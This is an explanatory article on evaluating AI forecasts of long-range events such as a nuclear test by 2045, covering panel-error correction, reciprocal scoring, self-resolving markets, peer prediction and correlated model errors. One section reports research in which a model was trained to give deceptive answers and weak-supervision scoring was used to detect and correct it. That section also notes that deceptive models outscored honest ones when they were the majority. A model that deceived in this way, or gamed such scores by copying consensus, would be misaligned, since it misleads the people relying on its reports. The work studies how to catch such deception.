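To see why this works, suppose the event happened. The panel says "yes" with probability 1 − e and "no" with probability e. If we average the two corrected scores using these probabilities as weights, the S(p, 0) terms cancel and S(p, 1) is multiplied by [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e), which equals 1. The average is therefore the score that the real outcome would have given. The same holds if the event didn't happen.

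For a forecast of 90% and a panel that is wrong 5% of the time, the Brier scores are as follows.

| | Panel says yes | Panel says no | Average if it happened | Average if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.050 | 0.770 |
| Corrected | −0.034 | 0.854 | 0.010 | 0.810 |

Individual corrected Brier scores can be negative, but only the averages matter. The correction also restores the incentive to report the forecaster's actual estimate. Without it, a forecaster that estimates an event is 90% likely would do best to report 86%, because on that estimate this panel will say "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%.

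Correcting for the panel's errors makes the scores noisier. On questions with even odds, the planner needs about 1.2 times as many questions for the same precision if the panel's error rate is 5%, and 25 times as many if it is 40%. For events that happen 2% of the time, even a 5% error rate means she needs four times as many. Liu and Chen also give a version with separate error rates for "yes" and "no", which she would need if her panel tended to miss secret tests but rarely reported one that hadn't happened.

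She can estimate the error rate from how often the panelists agree. If two raters are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Lehner and colleagues observed 79% agreement, which gives a = 88%. When they adjusted for mistakes at that rate, the calibration results hardly changed. Among events that the documents gave about a 90% chance, the share that had happened rose from 80% to 84%. Liu and Chen use agreement among three raters as well as two, which lets them estimate the two error rates separately.

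A probability estimate doesn't need this correction for ranking, provided the 2030 panel meets Holzmann and Klar's condition of being right on average.

### When the panel and the forecaster are wrong together

All of this depends on the panel's errors being unrelated to the forecasts. Suppose a panel is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, the error rate the correction assumes, each time because it accepts a popular story about events that never happened. Model A's forecasts follow the same story and give each of those events a 90% chance, while Model B gives each 10%. The two models' forecasts are identical on the other 95 questions.

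| Average over the five questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the real outcomes | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Uncorrected score from the panel | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Corrected score from the panel | −0.034 | 0.854 |

B is really the better forecaster, by 0.04 over the full 100 questions. The panel's verdicts put A ahead by 0.04, and the correction widens A's lead slightly. A larger panel wouldn't help if its members believed the same story. The planner wouldn't notice anything wrong either, because the panelists would agree with one another and their estimated error rate would be close to zero.

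### Predicting the panel instead of the event

A forecaster that knows a panel will score it has an incentive to predict the panel's estimate instead of the event. The usual reply is that later experts know more, so a forecaster can predict their estimate well only by understanding the event. This is true if the panel is calibrated and knows everything the forecaster knew. The forecaster's best prediction of the panel's estimate is then its own forecast of the event, as in Arun's chain.

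But suppose the model's 35% estimate rests on shipping records that no specialist examines, and the panel will say 15% whatever happens. The model would then receive a penalty of (0.35 − 0.15)² = 0.04 for reporting that estimate, while a model that had copied the specialists' opinion in 2026 would get a perfect score.

So the reply depends on new evidence reaching the panel, and seniority can't replace that evidence. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that the accuracy of American predictions was at best weakly related to technical expertise. To see whether the panel has learned anything, the planner should also record the specialists' estimates in 2026 and check whether the model predicts the 2030 panel better than those estimates do. She should keep the questions on which the panel's estimate barely changed, since four years with little news are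 also evidence. If panelists consult language models, their estimates may also reflect the forecaster's own opinion.

Later experts have the clearest advantage when new facts emerge, as when inspectors reach a test site or a government opens its archives. Their advantage is much smaller when the dispute is over what the words mean. In LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. In 2025, according to one of the report's authors, some people thought that AI had already reached this scenario. Bouchard, commenting on titotal's post, put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. Five more years of evidence may not resolve this disagreement, because it is partly about how well a machine has to do something before it counts. The planner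 would learn more by asking the panel about the dishwasher and the software jobs separately.

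## Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other

Instead of waiting until 2030 for an estimate to score against, the planner could have another group of forecasters answer the same question this week. But unlike a panel in 2030, this group would not have seen any later evidence. Its answers are useful only if the forecasters agree because they are all close to the truth, and they could agree for other reasons.

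### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the simplest method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The planner would use it as follows:

1. Recruit forecasters with good records on short questions.
2. Split them into two groups that can't communicate, and keep the membership secret.
3. Ask everyone for the chance of a nuclear test by 2045, explaining that the score will depend on the other group's answers.
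4. Let the members of each group share evidence and argue among themselves.
5. Take the median of each group, and pay each forecaster more the smaller the squared difference between their answer and the other group's median.

Because the scoring doesn't use the outcome, the method also works for questions that will never resolve. The planner could ask for the chance of a test if her ministry offers a security guarantee tomorrow, and for the chance if it doesn't, and treat the difference as the effect of the guarantee. Without "tomorrow", the forecasts could also reflect the circumstances that would lead the ministry to offer one. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks. Someone who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a requirement than without one, because governments tend to require masks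 when an epidemic is bad. Assuming an immediate decision, with everything else unchanged, removes that confusion.

### Why forecasters might settle on the truth, and why they might not

The case for reciprocal scoring is that a forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly can best predict its median by doing the same. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, because no forecaster can gain by being the only one to change their answer.

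Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other can produce more than one equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. Zero takes no work, 100 million comes from a quick search, and 500 million comes from serious modeling. Agreeing on any of these numbers wins the prize, and none of them can gain by switching alone. Zero and 100 million stop being equilibria if everybody knows that Anna will do the modeling whatever happens, and that anyone who does it will arrive at 500 million. The first assumption is plausible, but it is harder to believe that careful forecasters will all reach the same answer about 2045.

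Karger and colleagues also give a formal model. Each forecaster receives an unbiased but noisy signal of the true value θ, and more effort makes the signal more precise. She then picks the forecast f that minimizes the expected value of

a(f − θ)² + b(f − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average forecast of the others, a is how much she cares about being right and b is the size of the prize for agreement. Her best answer is

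f = [a E(θ) + b E(f̄)] / (a + b).

If the others report their own signals, their errors cancel and f̄ equals θ. Both expectations then equal her signal, so she reports it too.

This model leaves out evidence that everyone shares, and adding it changes the result. Suppose the question is how many warheads a country will have in 2045. The published figure is 100, while a forecaster's own equally reliable research gives 200. Her honest estimate is 150. She expects the others' research to average 150 as well, but they have also read the published figure, so their honest answers should average 125. If they reason as she does, they will move towards 100 too, and she should expect their answers to average 112.5. If everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all end up at 100, and the forecasts no longer reflect any private research. Karger and colleagues cite a similar result by Waggoner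 and Chen, who showed that paying two people to agree brings out only what both already know.

Only a forecaster's wish to be right, a, keeps the answer from moving all the way to the published figure. If a equals b, the forecaster in the example answers 133. Many people care about being right, but a model trained only on this score has no such term in its objective, so it would score best by copying the published figure.

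Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has found it can therefore assume that the other team has it too. But 50 copies of one model using the same search tool might all find the article or all miss it. Copies placed on both teams would also tend to give the same answers, even without a secret agreement to cheat.

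### An experiment with 1,284 people

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, after excluding 195 who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Seventeen superforecasters took part separately. Everyone answered ten questions about June 30, less than four weeks away, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each question, they had up to five minutes and a link to past data, and they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

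The researchers assigned the 1,284 people at random to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes and another to be closest to the superforecasters' answers. In the control group, a lottery decided the prizes. The table gives errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. (The control group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters pulled its average up.)

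| Group | Size | Basis for the prize | Median error | Average error | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Lottery | −0.34 | 0.00 | 37 |
| Outcome scoring | 423 | Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.18 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.12 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Real outcomes | −0.87 | −0.83 | 135 |

The reciprocal group was significantly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly from the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.40). But the average improvement was smaller with reciprocal scoring (0.12) than with outcome scoring (0.18). Each figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so reciprocal scoring may have kept all of the benefit of outcome scoring or hardly any.

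On a second measure, which used all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03). This is poor evidence against reciprocal scoring, because the measure favored narrow ranges. It added up the squared distance of each percentile from the true value, so the best strategy was to give the same number five times. The outcome group's ranges were narrower. For new cases in India, they typically ran from 74,000 to 158,000, compared with 65,000 to 197,000 in the reciprocal group.

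The experiment shows that people will make an effort to match a panel they trust. It doesn't test the full method, because participants were predicting superforecasters rather than each other, and the superforecasters' own prize depended on the real outcomes. The instructions also told participants that being accurate was the best way to win. The questions were about the next few weeks, so the researchers could count on the superforecasters' answers being close to the truth, which nobody could do for questions about 2045.

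### Two teams that agreed about COVID-19

In a second study, two teams predicted each other's medians. Karger and colleagues recruited about a dozen proven forecasters for each team in the summer of 2020 and gave them two weeks. The teams forecast American deaths from COVID-19 if policy didn't change, and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies.

The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to have no effect in 2020. Later research supported their view that contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people did relatively little. But it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had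 ranked as the best single policy.

Nobody can score those policy forecasts, but the baseline forecasts resolved, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters expected 110,000 and put the 95th percentile at 300,000, but the count had passed 300,000 by the end of September. A planner who saw only how well the teams agreed would not have known that the forecasts were too low.

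Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters filled in an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Seven respondents had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three thought they might have information that the other team lacked. The score gave these three a reason to hold back the knowledge that the planner most wants.

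A model's score can also depend mainly on which group it has to predict. This would happen on the question of human extinction, because superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities that differed by a factor of six.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) try to solve the problem of private information in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Their forecasters answer one at a time, and each sees all the earlier answers. After every answer, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last forecast is the reference for paying everyone else, except the final k forecasters, who get a flat fee. The last forecaster has seen everyone's answers and so should know more than any of them.

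Each forecaster earns money by improving on the previous answer. If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the reference is r, the payment is

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)].

This is the improvement in cross-entropy, the logarithmic score averaged over the two outcomes using the reference r as the probability. Someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 40% gains 0.067 if the reference turns out to be 50% and loses 0.066 if it turns out to be 20%.

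Since the reference forecaster sees the earlier answers, an earlier forecaster may be tempted to mislead her. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster has good reason to answer 49%, and the reference forecaster, who answers after him, has almost no evidence of her own. If he reports 49%, she will say about the same, and his cross-entropy score will be −0.693. If he pretends to have evidence for 99%, she will believe him and say about 99%, and he will score −0.055. The two forecasters agree in both cases, but the logarithmic score is higher when they agree on a probability close to certainty.

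The cure is to put enough independent evidence between the two of them. Suppose each forecaster has one clue about the outcome, which is right with probability c. From the general bound that Srinivasan and colleagues prove, the gap between a forecaster's own estimate and the reference he expects is at most

¼ [c/(1 − c) − (1 − c)/c] × [2√(c(1 − c))]ᵏ,

where k is the number of later clues the reference forecaster has seen. The last factor shrinks as k grows, so a lie has less and less effect. To guarantee a gap below one percentage point, k must be 45 if the clues are right 70% of the time, 149 if they are right 60% of the time and 461 at 55%. Clues about 2045 are likely to be weak, so the planner would need a long line of forecasters.

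If k is large enough, anyone who expects the others to be honest also expects to score strictly higher by being honest than by lying. The required k depends on how similar the implications of two different clues can be. An organizer who doesn't know how similar they can be can still get an approximate version of the result by choosing k so that nobody expects to gain more than some small amount by lying.

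Both versions rest on strong assumptions. The forecasters must be perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and they must start from the same probabilities. Different clues must lead to different forecasts, and every clue must be somewhat informative without being decisive. Most importantly, the clues must be independent once the outcome is fixed. Two specialists who rely on the same intelligence report break that condition, and so might two models trained on the same articles. Later answers would then repeat an error instead of diluting it.

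Honesty is again only one equilibrium. Everyone could also repeat the first number, which is stable but less attractive than honesty because it pays nothing to anyone after the first forecaster. Srinivasan and colleagues also found a much worse case in a variant where each forecaster's reference is someone a fixed, even number of places later. Successive forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts, which is one reason to use a single final reference.

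### Manipulation, and an experiment with urns

A government with a secret weapons program might be willing to lose money to make the forecast look reassuring. In an ordinary prediction market, other traders can bet against the false price and collect when the truth comes out. But in a market that settles itself, they profit from correcting the price only if the final forecaster agrees with the correction.

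The simplest design pays everyone according to the closing price. It is also the easiest to attack, because a manipulator who knows when the market closes can set the price just before then. Closing the market at a random time makes this harder. If 5 of 100 participants are manipulators and everyone arrives in random order, there is a 5% chance that a manipulator comes last. But even an honest person who comes last may have taken the manipulators' earlier false answers as evidence. The honesty theorem doesn't apply to manipulators, because it assumes that people care only about what the market pays them.

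*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* raises a more basic objection, that a market that pays out on its own price is a bubble with no underlying value. It also describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid out on the final prices, and the market proved right about 75% of the findings. This isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments.

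Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) are more optimistic in *Self-Resolving Information Markets*. They argue that traders have to coordinate on something, and the question is the only thing all of them can see, so they will probably answer it at face value. They tested this with six people over ten rounds. In each round, three traded in an ordinary market and three in one that settled at its own closing price. Traders in both markets estimated the share of black balls in the same hidden urn after seeing five balls drawn one at a time. The markets closed at a random moment after the last draw.

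The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the ninth round, in which the true share was 28%, but the ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one at 24%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014, respectively. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the experiment was too small for statistical conclusions, and that their instructions, which described the price as the market's judgment of the urn, may have encouraged people to answer the question as asked. Ahlstrom-Vij's follow-up, *Self-resolving Information Markets: A Comparative Study*, again found the two kinds of market almost equally accurate.

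An urn is an easy case for this argument because the traders had nothing to coordinate on except the draws. On the planner's question, they could also coordinate on published estimates and the opinions of well-known specialists, which are at least as visible as the evidence.

### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets both reward forecasters for being close to someone else's answer. They belong to a wider family called peer prediction, many forms of which reward an answer for what it reveals about other people's answers, even if the answers differ. For example, a student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess which mistake the others will make.

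Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted this idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their method has three roles. The source is the model whose answer is under evaluation, the target is another model that has answered the same question, and the expert is a third model, often a much smaller one. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

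ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and each gets the total of its scores as source.

Suppose the planner asks several models which country is most likely to test a weapon next. The target names country X, which the expert had given a 20% probability. If reading the source's answer raises that to 60%, the source scores ln 3, or 1.10. If a different source argues for country Y and the expert's probability for X drops from 20% to 10%, that source scores −0.69, even if Y is the next to test a weapon.

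The average score over many answers equals the mutual information between the source's answer and the target's, provided the expert's probabilities are correct. Distorting an answer or leaving part of it out can't increase this mutual information. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts from the same probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected score. If their starting probabilities differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many varied participants and experts.

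For the planner, this has one advantage over reciprocal scoring, because a model that repeats the well-known consensus earns almost nothing if the expert already expected other models to say the same. But shared mistakes also count as mutual information. If two models have learned the same false story about country X, each one's answer helps the expert predict the other's, and both score well.

### What happened when language models took part

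Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law, medicine and reading comprehension. The models wrote out their reasoning, usually in 300 to 1,000 words. All the questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

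Peer prediction did best when the expert was much weaker than the models it helped score. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and loses more points.

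Spotting deliberate lies is easier than spotting errors. On individual questions, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correct answers was at most 0.19, with an expert model of half a billion parameters. It fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, while a direct judge of that size reached 0.24. Averaging scores over whole fields raised the correlations, but they varied widely.

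| Field | Correlation between peer-prediction score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| All science and technology fields | 0.66 |
| All other fields | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

A question about nuclear proliferation resembles the entries at the bottom of this table more than those at the top. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in science because models' expectations differ less there before they see each other's answers.

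The scores also depend on how many participants are honest. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model lost points, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

These experiments did not test forecasting, because the models answered settled questions instead of giving probabilities for future events. Most of the deceptive models had been told to mislead, so the experiments provide little evidence about a majority that is sincere but wrong, which is the greater danger with a question about 2045.

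The planner could run a more relevant test herself, using several hundred questions that resolved after the models she is considering were released. She would ask models from different developers for their own probability on each question and their prediction of the other models' median. She could then check whether the models rank in the same order by how well they predict the median as by Brier score. She should look separately at the questions on which the median was badly wrong, because on the rest, a model that merely follows the others will do well by both measures.

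## Measuring how independent the language models are

If three models from different companies all put the chance of a nuclear test by 2045 at about 35%, the planner may trust that figure more than she would trust one model's. How much more she should trust it depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If all three learned the same false account of a weapons program, their agreement is no extra evidence for the figure.

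### From errors to an effective number of forecasters

She can measure the overlap on resolved questions, preferably ones that resolved after the release of every model she is testing:

1. Put the same questions to each model separately and record its probabilities.
2. Calculate each model's signed error on each question, p − y, where p is its probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0).
3. For each pair of models, calculate the correlation between their errors across all the questions. The average over all pairs is r.
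4. Convert r into an effective number of forecasters, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of models.

The formula for the effective number of forecasters comes from the variance of an average. If each model's errors have variance σ² and every pair of models has error correlation r, the average of N errors has variance σ²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. If the models were independent, the variance would be σ²/N. The effective number is therefore the number of independent forecasters, each with error variance σ², whose average error would have the same variance.

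| Error correlation r | Three models | Ten models | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, going from three models to ten gains almost nothing. The formula also leaves out any bias the models share, because a correlation subtracts each model's average error. If every model is ten points too high, their average is also ten points too high.

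Correlated errors also limit other kinds of forecasting. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports a 34% improvement from the ensemble of COVID-19 models run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have given a 97% improvement.

### What three models had in common

The correlation of 0.77 comes from Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, who put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model saw a question's title and background and replied with a single probability. The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. (Spiro puts the effective number at about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.18.)

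The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have known some of the answers. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without those questions the average correlation was 0.78, so answers that all three models knew don't explain the result. The filter would miss an answer that only one model knew, but that would tend to make the models look more independent.

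However, a high correlation doesn't prove that models share mistakes. All the models err in the same direction on every yes-or-no question, because every forecast below 100% is too low if the event happens and every forecast above 0% is too high if it doesn't. Suppose each event has a 20% chance and two models each flip their own coin to answer 0% or 40%. Their mistakes are unrelated, but the correlation between their signed errors is 0.8.

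The way to correct for this follows from a formula in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), which splits the expected Brier score into the randomness of the outcome, U, and the model's own error. In the coin example, U is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and each model's own error adds 0.04, which gives 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. If V is the variance of the signed errors, the correlation between the models' own errors is roughly

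(rV − U)/(V − U).

Nobody knows U for real questions, but it can't exceed the Brier score of a good human crowd, because that score is U plus the crowd's own error. In Spiro's data the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. After subtracting the models' average biases, V is about 0.16, and the corrected correlation is at least about 0.5. Three models would be worth at most about 1.5 independent forecasters, and ten at most about 1.7. This estimate is rough, because leaks would distort it and some of the shared error may come from news that the crowd had and the models lacked, but it suggests that the models shared many mistakes.

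Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to follow the models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the answers the models later gave (a correlation of 0.20). This could have happened because both were approaching the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' answers, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models, so they had less reason than most people to copy them.

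Finally, Spiro compared average errors by subject. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd and the models overestimated similar kinds of events, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. Both were about 25 points too high on technology. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but there were only five categories and the change was not significant (p = 0.92). The technology category had only 16 questions before the launch and eight after it. With so few questions, a couple of surprising outcomes would shift the average errors of both the crowd and the models in the same direction.

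### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. For newer models, the closest measurement is by Li, Li and Cong (2026) in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* They put 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions to four Claude models, up to version 4.6, and two older Qwen models. They correlated the models' squared errors, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Spiro's. The average correlation was 0.42 on questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.62 on those that resolved from the middle of 2025 onwards. The rise was concentrated among the Claude models.

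The likely reason is that models remember different outcomes but hedge in similar ways when they have to forecast. A test on old questions can therefore make models look more independent than they are. The later questions may not have removed this effect, because three of the four Claude models had knowledge cutoffs after the later period began.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained for forecasting. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi gave similar probabilities, while Grok and the Mantic model differed more from them. The best team of five forecasts used every model except Kimi. Removing Grok and choosing the best remaining team lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where 50% answers earn 0 and perfect foresight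 earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The exact figures are uncertain, since Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals.

More capable models may have more mistakes in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. These were exam questions, so the result may not carry over to forecasts.

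### How post-training makes copies of a model agree

Models from different developers go through similar post-training, which often includes preference optimization, where a model is shown pairs of answers and trained to favor the one that people, or another model, preferred. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested how preference optimization affects the correlation between models' errors.

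In the main experiment, copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded in a simulated prediction market. Each question had one true and one false answer and came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Every copy started with $100, received the current prices, and bought an answer if its confidence in that answer was higher than the price. The copies traded for three rounds on each question and kept their winnings for the next question.

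The errors of ten copies of a language model had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies to a market brought no detectable gain in accuracy. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right between 66% and 70% of the time, while a single copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time.

To isolate the cause, Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimization.

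| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 variant, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Llama variant performed close to chance before this step, which may explain part of its low initial correlation. The Tulu results are more convincing.

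All of these correlations are between runs of the same model. A model that always gave the same answer would have an error correlation of 1 without being any less accurate, and accuracy rose in all three comparisons. So preference optimization reduces what the planner can gain by asking one model many times. The experiment doesn't show that preference optimization makes models from different companies share mistakes, although that is possible if the companies train on similar preferences.

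### Learning how to weight the models

A simple average gives a model full weight even if it nearly duplicates another. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tried learning the weights from data instead. He collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold, without letting the models search the web. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's knowledge cutoff.

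| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. The logistic regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were more independent of the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to individual accuracy (−0.08). Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

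This supports measuring independence, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. Answering 50% every time would also have achieved most of the improvement over the simple average. Douven found a formula using only two models that scored 0.243, almost as well as the regression, but it can produce only probabilities between 27% and 73%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

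The same data show how leakage can distort a comparison between models. Douven averaged the forecasts of ten cloud models and, separately, those of five small models that ran on local computers. On the original 208 questions, many of which had resolved before some models' cutoffs, the small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse than the cloud models'. On the 94 uncontaminated questions, it was 8.9% worse. Much of the cloud models' lead on the original set seems to have come from outcomes in their training data. But on the uncontaminated questions, both groups scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, so the smaller gap is weak evidence about models that forecast well.

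*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo et al., 2026) used more data, with 70 machine forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined using learned weights, matched or beat the strongest single forecaster. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some of these successes may be luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

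### Why the correlation may be higher for 2045

All of these measurements use questions that resolved quickly. Models can draw on different news reports and recent data for such questions, but when asked whether a nuclear test will occur by 2045, they may all rely on the same few histories of proliferation and the same well-known expert forecasts.

Suppose that on short questions, leaving aside the randomness of outcomes, errors from shared sources have a standard deviation of 5 points and each model's separate errors have a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the models' errors is then 5²/(5² + 10²) = 0.2, and ten models are equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters. If on long questions the shared errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and the separate errors 5, the correlation is 0.9 and the ten models are equivalent to only 1.1 independent forecasters. These numbers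 are invented, and no study has yet measured the correlation on long-range questions. It could be lower than on short questions if models with little evidence guess in different ways.

The planner can look for a trend by measuring the correlation at each horizon on ForecastBench. She should correct each measurement for the randomness of outcomes, because events further off are usually less certain, and that alone can raise the correlation. If the corrected correlation rises between a week and a year, she has a reason to expect a higher value for 2045.

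She can also calculate today how much averaging will help on the 2045 question itself. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. If three models answer 30%, 35% and 40%, that variance is 0.0017. The average forecast's squared error will be lower than the models' average squared error by exactly that much, whether or not anyone tests a weapon. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tested recent models on 104 football matches, the improvement was only 0.0047.

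### Making the forecasts more independent

Using different base models is the best-supported way to make forecasters' errors more independent. When Begin and colleagues compared four families of small models, the error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. With ten forecasters, that difference raises the effective number of independent forecasters from 1.4 to 2.2. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern among 21 AI judges that labeled products, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

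Independence doesn't make up for poor forecasts. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten recent models on 150 markets from the exchange Kalshi. The model whose errors had the least in common with the market's was the second least accurate of the ten. The best pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, had a Brier score 4.1% worse than the market's, compared with 6.8% for Claude alone.

The planner can also give the models different evidence. One might read inspection reports, another trade records and a third the history of earlier weapons programs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that groups of models revise their forecasts more substantially and are less prone to herding when each model has its own evidence. Giving them different evidence is probably the most relevant step for 2045 because it directly addresses the models' reliance on shared texts, but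 it works only if the documents don't all repeat the same original source. The survey also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones. The planner should record every model's forecast before discussion starts so that she can still measure how independent the models were.

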